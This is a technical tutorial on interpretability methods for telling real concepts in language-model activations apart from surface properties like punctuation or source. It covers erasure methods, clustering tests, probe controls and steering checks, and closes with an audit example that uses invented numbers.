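Researchers can remove a surface property without removing the concept if the two vary independently. If they are correlated, the usual corrections also remove part of the concept, and if they always occur together in the sample, no correction can separate them. Some methods need no additional data or labels, while others need a second dataset, labels for the surface property, or labels for the concept.

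### Dropping the leading principal components

The simplest correction needs no labels. The researcher computes the first $r$ principal components $w_1,\dots,w_r$ and subtracts each activation's part along them:

$$\tilde x = x-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\bigl(w_j\cdot(x-\bar x)\bigr)\,w_j.$$

Removing the top principal components assumes that the largest differences are the unwanted ones. This is reasonable for language models in which the first component (PC1) mostly reflects massive activations, and Delisle and Tan relied on it when they removed PC1 before training SAEs. It is risky for a dataset of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, where harm itself may be the largest difference.

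Most of the evidence comes from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and learn to place texts with similar meanings close together. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, found that PC1 separated German from French summaries of Swiss court cases almost exactly. For summaries of US Supreme Court cases from LexisNexis and Wikipedia, they measured how often a summary's nearest neighbour was the other source's summary of the same case. Removing PC1 raised this rate from 18% to 36% with the model E5-small but left it at 23% with MiniLM, another small model, presumably because source was not the largest difference in MiniLM's vectors.

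The evidence is mixed on whether this correction makes the vectors less useful for other tasks. Fan and colleagues computed PC1 on one dataset and removed it from the vectors in five unrelated legal search tasks. On one task, MiniLM's score fell from 0.86 to about 0.01. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), Kiepura, Ash and colleagues tested the same model on the same tasks and found that removing one or a few directions generally did little harm. Removing one of 384 dimensions should rarely scramble a ranking completely, so the drop may come from how Fan and colleagues implemented the removal.

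### Contrastive PCA

A second dataset can show which variation is unwanted. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, compare the target data with a background dataset that has the unwanted variation but not the variation of interest. If $C_X$ and $C_Y$ are the covariance matrices of the target and the background, the method finds

$$\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\; v^\top (C_X-\alpha C_Y)\,v.$$

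With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary PCA. Larger values penalise directions along which the background also varies.

In the two-property model, question marks added 2.25 to the variance and a rare concept added 0.99, so PC1 aligned with the question-mark direction. Suppose the background consists of inputs without the concept, half of which end in a question mark. Ignoring noise, which affects both directions equally, the question-mark direction scores $2.25(1-\alpha)$ and the concept direction scores 0.99. The concept direction therefore scores higher once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.56. But if every background input ends in a question mark, the background has no variance in the question-mark direction, so that direction's score stays at 2.25.

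Abid and colleagues pasted handwritten 0s and 1s onto photographs of grass. In a plot of the first two principal components, the two digits were hard to tell apart. With other photographs of grass as the background dataset and $\alpha=2$, the images formed two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of bikes or sky worked about as well, so the background dataset need not match the unwanted variation exactly. They also analyzed protein measurements from mice that had received shock therapy. With untreated mice as the background dataset, the treated mice formed two groups that mostly matched whether they had Down syndrome.

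A researcher's expectations can bias the choice of $\alpha$. The algorithm tries 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000 and shows a few plots that differ. A researcher who keeps the plot with the expected clusters has in effect used labels to choose it. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) extends the contrastive approach to several backgrounds at once. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) presents a method for a different setting, in which the researcher erases a whole second set of vectors. That method illustrates a drawback discussed below.

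### Linear erasure with labels

If the researcher has labels for the surface property, linear erasure can target it directly. LEACE looks for the smallest change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance, that leaves every coordinate uncorrelated with the label. For a yes/no property, let $v$ be the difference between the mean activations of inputs with and without it, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The formula in *LEACE* then reduces to

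$$r(x)=x-\frac{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar x)}{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\;v.$$

This removes one direction and gives both groups the same mean. For a property with $C$ categories, such as language, it removes up to $C-1$ directions.

When groups have equal means, a linear probe does no better than guessing on the data used for fitting, but the groups can still differ in shape. Suppose that along some direction half the German texts lie at −2 and half at +2, while all the French texts lie at 0. Both means are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove there. A non-linear probe can still identify the language from the distance to 0, and k-means with three clusters would also separate the languages.

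Fan and colleagues' opening example uses summaries of US congressional bills and tweets by senators. When they clustered the vectors with k-means, many clusters came mostly from one source. After they erased source with LEACE, the clusters they show were more evenly mixed and still coherent, including one about immigration. They give no scores for this example, but they measured the effect on other collections with ten embedding models. The table shows some of their results. Purity is measured against 21 policy topics, and retrieval is the share of texts whose nearest neighbour is their counterpart.

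| Texts | Erased property | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, news and executive orders | Source | MiniLM | Purity | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Bills, news and executive orders | Source | GIST-small | Purity | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| US court summaries, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | E5-base | Retrieval | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Swiss court summaries, German and Italian | Language | E5-large | Retrieval | 0.18 | 0.83 |

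Erasure improved topic purity for every model and combination of sources, though the clusters were still far from matching the topics. Retrieval gains were larger where PC1 explained more of the variance (correlation 0.79), as one would expect if the erased property had dominated the distances between texts. Erasure barely changed performance on unrelated search and similarity tasks. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which supplied only a handful.

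### Clusters as stand-in labels

Researchers often don't know where each text came from. Kiepura and colleagues therefore ran k-means first and gave LEACE each text's cluster as its label in place of its true source. They chose the number of clusters by silhouette score. If the clusters match the sources, LEACE gives the same result as it would with the true labels.

The table shows the main results for E5-small on two collections. One contains 2,784 Swiss court summaries, each in German, French and Italian. The other contains 7,506 summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources. The AUROC columns show how well a new probe recovers the language or source from texts not used for fitting, so lower is better. Retrieval is how often a text's counterpart is among its ten nearest neighbours.

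| Collection | Correction | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.492 |
| Swiss | PC1 removed | 0.906 | 0.997 | 0.897 |
| Swiss | LEACE, k-means clusters | 0.577 | 0.924 | 0.969 |
| Swiss | LEACE, true labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.969 |
| US | None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.626 |
| US | PC1 removed | 0.882 | 0.979 | 0.721 |
| US | LEACE, k-means clusters | 0.699 | 0.905 | 0.787 |
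| US | LEACE, true labels | 0.615 | 0.880 | 0.800 |

The clusters in the Swiss texts evidently corresponded to the three languages. In the US texts, the clusters matched the sources less well, and results varied much more from run to run than they did with true labels. Non-linear probes could still recover a lot of information after linear erasure, but removing the linear part alone nearly doubled retrieval performance on the Swiss texts.

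Kiepura and colleagues identify two causes of weak erasure, one of which is removing too few directions. Three languages differ along two directions, so removing only PC1 leaves the other direction in place. Removing PC2 as well cut the linear AUROC on the Swiss texts from 0.906 to 0.634 and raised retrieval to 0.968.

The other cause is a poor match between the clusters and the unwanted property. On the US texts, the adjusted Rand index between clusters and sources was 0.74 for E5-small but 0.08 for MiniLM. Erasing MiniLM's clusters removed little of the source information. Source could still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.611 after erasing the true labels. Having the right number of clusters doesn't prevent this mismatch. There were two sources, and k-means found two clusters in both models, but MiniLM's clusters were almost unrelated to source.

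A mismatch can do harm, because the clusters may reflect the concept, and erasing them would then remove what the researcher wanted to keep. Cluster-Norm carries the same risk. MiniLM's retrieval on the US texts rose slightly, so the damage did not occur there, but a researcher without source labels could not have known that in advance.

Removing more directions to be safe can also weaken the topic clusters. On a collection of bills, news and executive orders, Kiepura and colleagues removed about 20 principal components. This lowered the linear AUROC for source to 0.69, but it also lowered topic purity to 0.215, from 0.242 for the uncorrected vectors. LEACE with true labels removes only two directions and did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.658 and a purity of 0.352.

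These collections also make erasure easier. Every Swiss decision exists in all three languages, so a decision's language is unrelated to its content. For the policy documents, the researchers took at most 64 texts per topic from each source, which kept topic and source nearly independent. They did not study surface properties that correlate with meaning.

### Word length and analogies

Researchers can also use labels for the concept to find unwanted variation. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for analogies among SAE features. If "Austria" is to "Vienna" as "Switzerland" is to "Bern", the vector from country to capital should point the same way in both pairs. Their initial search found mostly noise.

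To find out why, they examined Gemma-2-2B's activations for pairs of words with known relations, such as country and capital. In the embedding layer, the first principal component of the differences between paired words' activations mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", which distorts the comparison with "Austria" and "Vienna".

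They removed such variation with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA looks for directions that separate labelled groups while keeping each group compact:

$$\max_w\ \frac{w^\top S_B\,w}{w^\top S_W\,w},$$

where $S_B$ is the covariance between the group means and $S_W$ is the covariance within groups. All country–capital pairs belong to one group, so length differences among them count as within-group variation, and LDA avoids directions where these are large. After the projection, the pairs formed tighter groups and the analogies were much closer to parallel.

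This supports the idea that word length can hide a relation, but Li and colleagues showed the improvement only in the model's activations for word pairs, not in the SAE features they had started with. The groups also became tighter partly because LDA is designed to tighten them. With fewer word pairs than dimensions, LDA can make even arbitrary groups look compact, so testing new pairs or shuffling the relation labels would be a useful check.

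### What erasure takes from a correlated concept

The cost of a correlation is easy to calculate in the two-property model. Suppose half the inputs end in a question mark and half have the concept. The question mark shifts activations by 3 along $u_1$, the concept shifts them by 2 along $u_2$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between the properties is $r$, inputs with and without a question mark differ on average by

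$$v=3u_1+2r\,u_2.$$

The second term is there because the concept is more common among inputs with question marks. LEACE removes the whole of $v$. In the plane of $u_1$ and $u_2$, that leaves a single coordinate,

$$\frac{6\,(s_2-r\,s_1)}{\sqrt{9+4r^2}}+\text{noise},$$

where $s_1$ is 1 for a question mark and $s_2$ is 1 for the concept. The average difference between inputs with and without the concept is then

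$$\frac{6\,(1-r^2)}{\sqrt{9+4r^2}}.$$

The table shows how this changes as the two properties agree on more of the inputs. The AUROC columns show how well the remaining coordinate detects the concept, first across all inputs and then among inputs with the same ending.

| Agreement | $r$ | Concept's separation | AUROC, all inputs | AUROC, same ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
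| 75% | 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 97.5% | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | No such pairs |

At 90% agreement, erasure removes 68% of the concept's separation. Most inputs with the concept have a question mark, and most inputs without it don't. After erasure, these two groups lie only 0.35 apart. Among inputs with the same ending, those with and without the concept still lie 1.76 apart, so the activations keep most of the information about the concept. But neither clustering nor a linear probe on the full dataset would show it clearly, and a researcher who saw the AUROC of 0.66 might wrongly conclude that the model barely represents the concept.

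A projection designed to preserve the concept can't avoid this loss. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces a method that erases one property while exactly preserving the activations' covariance with another. The paper also proves that linear classifiers retrained without regularisation make the same predictions after any two projections that remove the same directions. In the 90% example, the method would restore the original difference between the concept's group means by stretching the remaining coordinate almost fivefold, but this would stretch the noise by the same factor.

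Erasing a surface feature can do the most damage when the model barely represents it. Suppose the model ignores question marks, but they are slightly more common among inputs with the concept. On average, activations for inputs with and without question marks then differ only by a small shift along the concept's direction. LEACE removes that direction completely, however small the shift, so the concept is lost. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* gives an extreme case in which several variables are erased and weak correlations are enough for LEACE to turn every vector into zero.

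One remedy is to fit the eraser on a crossed dataset, where $r=0$ and $v=3u_1$, and then apply it to the original data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* instead proposes erasing only the differences that a surface property makes among inputs with the same concept label. In the example, this method also removes $3u_1$ and preserves the concept's full separation of 2, but it requires labels for both the concept and the surface property.

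The second remedy leaves the surface property partly predictable, and this is unavoidable. Suppose a correction hides the ending among inputs with the same concept label, so that inputs with the concept have mean $m_1$ and those without it have mean $m_0$, whatever their ending. The concept's frequency differs by $r$ between the two endings, so their means differ by

$$r\,(m_1-m_0).$$

This is zero only if the properties are uncorrelated or the concept's own linear signal is gone.

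*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also tested the problem on chest X-rays, in which chest tubes are strongly associated with a collapsed lung. Erasing information about the tubes with LEACE made the diagnosis harder for a linear probe to detect, and the within-diagnosis version recovered most of the loss. The tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

### When the two always occur together

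If every input with the concept ends in a question mark and no other input does, the two groups differ by $3u_1+2u_2$. The effects of the question mark and the concept can't be separated in this sample, so a correction computed from it will be the same whether the question mark or the concept produced the whole difference. But it should remove the whole difference in the first case and none of it in the second.

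None of the refinements above works here. Reweighting can't produce a crossed dataset because two of the four combinations have no examples. Erasing within concept labels does nothing because all examples with the same label have the same ending. Holstege and colleagues' method requires the two properties to covary with the activations in different directions, but here the directions are the same. The regression on reasoning tasks had the same problem because each type of reasoning came from a single dataset.

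Only new inputs can help, but they don't have to include every missing combination. Comparing harmless prompts with and without a question mark would give the question mark's effect, $3u_1$. If the effect is the same in harmful prompts, subtracting it from the original difference would leave $2u_2$. To do the same for differences in source, a researcher would need harmless prompts from the collection that supplied the harmful ones, and many such collections contain none.

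## What tests justify calling a cluster a concept?

No single test is enough, because each one rules out only some of the alternatives. A strong case requires evidence that the activations form a real group and that this group follows the concept when surface properties vary independently, including in prompts from new sources. Claiming that the model also uses the concept requires showing that changing the activations changes the output. The table lists the tests in a practical order, starting with those that need only the existing activations.

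| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gap statistic, or a difference test corrected for clustering | The algorithm cut up one continuous cloud | Any real difference, including punctuation or massive activations |
| Comparison with a random model | Structure that an untrained network also passes on | Surface properties the model has learned to represent |
| Blind baseline | The cues that the baseline can use | Cues that it can't use |
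| Crossed design and new sources | The surface properties that vary independently of the concept | Properties that accompany the concept in every source |
| Control task, if there is a probe | The probe memorised its answers | Surface properties correlated with the labels |
| Steering or ablation, compared with random directions | The direction has no special effect on the output | Other meanings with the same effect |

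### Is there a cluster at all?

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and the best achievable sum of squared distances within clusters, $W_k$, falls with every extra cluster. A low $W_k$ is therefore no evidence of groups. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) introduced in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compares $W_k$ with its value on data without clusters:

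$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathbb{E}^*[\log W_k]-\log W_k.$$

$\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over artificial datasets, usually drawn uniformly from a box that encloses the real data. The rule is to choose the smallest $k$ for which

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1},$$

where $s_{k+1}$ is the standard error from the simulation.

In one dimension, for example, cutting uniform data in half divides $W$ by 4, so $\log W$ falls by 1.39. Cutting a single bell-shaped cloud in half leaves 36% of $W$, so $\log W$ falls by only 1.01. The gap for the cloud therefore shrinks by 0.37 from $k=1$ to $k=2$, and the rule selects one cluster. If the data instead consist of two equal groups with standard deviation 1 and means 10 apart, splitting them reduces $W$ from 26 to 1 per point. $\log W$ falls by 3.26, and the gap grows by 1.87. A third cluster would reduce the gap again, so the rule selects two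 clusters.

R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes a common implementation. By default, it aligns the box with the data's principal components and adds up plain distances instead of the squared distances that Tibshirani and colleagues proposed. Two studies that report "the gap statistic" may therefore have computed different things.

A concept can be present even when a test finds only one cluster ($k=1$). If a concept holds for half the inputs and shifts their activations by two standard deviations of the noise or less, the distribution along the concept's direction has a single peak. A linear probe could still classify up to 84% of the inputs correctly.

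### Testing for a difference between clusters

Another common check tests whether two clusters have different means. An ordinary significance test will almost always find a difference if the activations being tested were also used to define the clusters.

Suppose 100 activations come from one round cloud in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1. With $k=2$, k-means cuts the cloud into halves whose means are about 1.6 apart. For two groups of 50 chosen in advance, the probability of a distance of at least $t$ is

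$$P(\text{distance}\ge t)=e^{-t^2/0.08},$$

which is about $10^{-14}$ for $t=1.6$. The test thus reports an overwhelming difference in data with no groups, because k-means chose the halves to be far apart. More data make the p-value even smaller.

Clustering half of the data and testing on the other half doesn't help, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) explain in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. The researcher still has to assign the held-out points to clusters by their position, and then compares the positions of those clusters. In the example, the held-out points would also fall into two halves about 1.6 apart.

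The correction by Gao and colleagues compares the observed distance only with distances that would have led to the same clusters:

$$p=P\bigl(\lVert \bar X_1-\bar X_2\rVert\ge t\ \big|\ \text{the algorithm returns these clusters}\bigr).$$

To calculate it, they hold everything else about the data fixed and slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means. They then work out for which distances the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In the round cloud, some points lie very close to the cut, so a small slide would move one across. Suppose the clusters stay the same only at distances of 1.55 or more. The corrected p-value is then

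$$\frac{e^{-1.6^2/0.08}}{e^{-1.55^2/0.08}}\approx 0.14,$$

which is no evidence of a difference.

Gao and colleagues tried both tests on gene activity in 600 immune cells of a single type. Hierarchical clustering divided the cells into groups of 64, 428 and 108. The ordinary test gave $p<10^{-307}$ for every pair of groups, while the corrected test gave p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they clustered a mixture of three cell types, the corrected p-values were all below $10^{-27}$. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the correction to k-means.

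The corrected test can miss real differences when a few points lie near the boundary. In measurements of penguins, it gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species. It also assumes normally distributed noise whose variance is known or estimated from other data. Raw activations with massive values at a few tokens violate this assumption, so a researcher should exclude those tokens before running the test.

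None of this applies when a researcher compares the clusters with labels that weren't used to form them. To test whether the clusters match harm labels better than chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels many times and recompute purity each time. A significant result still doesn't show whether the clusters reflect harm or something that accompanies it in the data.

### Is the probe doing the work?

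Researchers often argue that a cluster is a concept by training a probe to predict the concept from the same activations. But a flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech from activations of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

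| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done nearly as well by memorising words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

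Selectivity also depends on the activations. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. Even when the tags are random, the activations may contain information that helps predict them, so low selectivity may reflect the model as well as the probe.

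The standard control, which trains a probe on random labels, must be changed for whole prompts. It works for words because they recur, so a probe can memorise each word's label and apply it to new text. Most prompts occur only once, so a probe trained on random labels for them will score close to chance on new prompts, however flexible it is. The control labels must therefore depend on something that recurs, such as the prompt's template or source.

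*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the control to a surface property, an activation's position in the model's written reasoning. Its probes predicted whether copying an activation from that reasoning into another run would succeed, which happened more often for early positions than late ones. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. The control probe could still learn the success rate at each position, but not which activations at that position succeeded. The real probes beat the control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain the probes' performance.

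A researcher comparing harmful and harmless prompts could shuffle the labels within each source. If all the harmful prompts come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, the shuffle changes nothing, and selectivity is exactly zero. That is the correct result, because such data can't be used to separate harm from source.

### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can detect a property that the model ignores, so researchers also change the activations and observe the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the two most common changes, steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of a unit-length direction $d$ to the activation $h$:

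$$h'=h+\alpha\,\Delta\,d.$$

$\Delta$ is the average distance between the two groups along $d$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes the variation along $d$, using the same formula as for removing a principal component.

A large enough change in any direction disrupts a model, so an effect means little without a comparison with random directions. Sahoo and colleagues added two steering vectors at once, each meant to push the model towards a different type of reasoning. The output became incoherent every time, but so did the output with pairs of random vectors. The incoherence therefore came from the size of the change. Without the random pairs, it might have looked like a conflict between two types of reasoning.

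In steering tests, the random vectors used for comparison must be as long as the real one. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors for individual languages raised accuracy on school maths problems to 65.9%, compared with 62.4% for random vectors of the same length. The language vectors did better in 10 of 12 languages, which would happen about 2% of the time if both kinds of vector were equally good and the languages were independent. On another dataset, the random vectors all had length 1 whatever the length of the real vectors, so differences there could come from length.

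An ablation test is too easy to pass if the random directions match the cluster's direction only in length. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of the total variance, so removing it changes almost nothing. A better comparison is to remove other directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the cluster's direction. With $N$ random directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$, so a test with 20 directions can't go below about 0.048.

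A failed steering test is weak evidence against a concept. Braun (2026) studied steering for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The vectors worked on average, but their effects varied between prompts and were unreliable for many behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the examples used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative examples were well separated along it. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A model might therefore use a concept even when steering fails.

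### Why a causal effect doesn't settle the meaning

Several different directions can have the same effect. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt for each behaviour, and they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a mathematical reason in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, the effect of a vector $v$ on the output is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each output score to each dimension of the activation. If $Jv_0=0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

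$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv.$$

The output is the same for $v$ and $v+v_0$, so we can't tell from it which vector represents the concept. This argument holds only if such a $v_0$ exists, at least approximately, and only for changes small enough for the linear approximation.

Their experiments are less conclusive. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. This changed the output scores by an average of only 0.12–0.13 standard deviations. But the added vectors had length 1. Adding one to a steering vector of length 5 would turn it by only 11 degrees, so we would expect its effect to stay much the same.

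Another test compared difference-of-means vectors with first principal components. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the output differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This test is stronger because the vectors are so different, but the effects would also be similar if neither vector changed the text much.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions each kind of evidence supports. If a direction in a layer's activations predicts refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations along that direction changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the direction is the model's only mechanism for refusal,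 or that the effect will extend to new kinds of attack.

A causal test alone can't establish what a cluster means. Suppose steering towards the "harmful" cluster makes a model refuse. The direction may represent harm, or it may represent alarming words that the model has learned to associate with refusal. Distinguishing between the two still requires prompts in which harm and alarming words vary independently.

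### A worked audit

In an audit with invented numbers, a researcher runs 500 harmful prompts from one collection and 500 harmless prompts from another through two models, A and B. The gap statistic indicates two clusters in each model's activations. The researcher names one cluster "harmful" and the other "harmless", according to the majority of prompts in each. The researcher then keeps the centroids and names fixed, and assigns each new prompt to the cluster with the nearer centroid. The score is the share of prompts in the correctly named cluster. On the original data this equals purity, but on new data it can fall below 0.5.

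| Data | Model A | Model B | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,000 prompts | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Matched pairs, 400 prompts | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| New source, 600 prompts | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

**Raw purity.** Both models score 0.92, so the original data give no reason to treat them differently.

**Blind baseline.** A classifier given only length, closing punctuation and word counts scores 0.98. Much of that score comes from punctuation, since 97% of the harmful prompts end in a full stop and 98% of the harmless ones end in a question mark. A score this high is realistic, as Noël found that word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.993 on a published set of harmful and harmless instructions, and length alone gave 0.799. The researcher can't yet conclude that either model's clusters reflect harm.

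**Purity after matching.** The researcher takes 200 harmful prompts and writes a harmless version of each, with the same grammar, similar length and the same final punctuation. Half of the pairs end in a full stop and half in a question mark. Model A's purity is still 0.88 and is similar for both endings. Model B's purity falls to 0.53. Its "harmful" cluster contains 184 of the 200 prompts that end in a full stop and 20 of the 200 that end in a question mark, so the cluster reflects punctuation.

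The blind classifier, trained on the original data, still scores 0.62 on the matched pairs, because making the harmless versions required replacing some harmful words. Model A scores much higher, but it may recognise words the classifier never saw in training.

**Transfer to a new source.** The next set has 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, all from one new collection. Many of the harmless prompts use alarming words, as in "How do I kill a Python process?", and many of the harmful ones use mild language. The blind classifier's score drops to 0.54. Model A scores 0.85, so neither the original source nor alarming vocabulary is likely to explain its clusters. Model B scores 0.56, slightly above chance, possibly because punctuation is weakly linked to harm in the new collection.

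In the causal test, the researcher adds the difference between the two centroids to each model's activations on 100 further harmless prompts. Each model normally refuses 3 of these prompts. For comparison, the researcher repeats the test with 99 random vectors of the same length.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the centroid difference | 64 | 8 |
| Most refusals with any random vector | 11 | 14 |
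| Random vectors with at least as many refusals | 0 of 99 | 31 of 99 |
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The centroid difference also contains the effect of punctuation, because the centroids come from the original data. The researcher measures the punctuation direction separately, using matched prompts with the same harm label but different endings. A vector of equal length in that direction produces only 6 refusals in Model A, so punctuation doesn't explain the 64 refusals.

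The evidence for Model A supports a concept close to harm that influences refusals. Model B's clusters reflect punctuation, so the name "harmful" is wrong. Model B may still represent harm along a direction with less variance, which the researcher could look for by training a probe on the matched pairs. If Model A had passed the matching and transfer tests but failed the causal one, the researcher could still say that its clusters track harm, but not that the model uses this information when it refuses.

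Model A's "harmful" cluster may still be a cluster of requests that the model is about to refuse, whether or not they are harmful. Harm and refusal usually coincide, so the researcher needs to test harmful prompts that Model A answers and harmless prompts that it refuses. If the cluster includes the harmful prompts it answers and excludes the harmless ones it refuses, the cluster follows harm. If the reverse is true, "refusal" is the better name.
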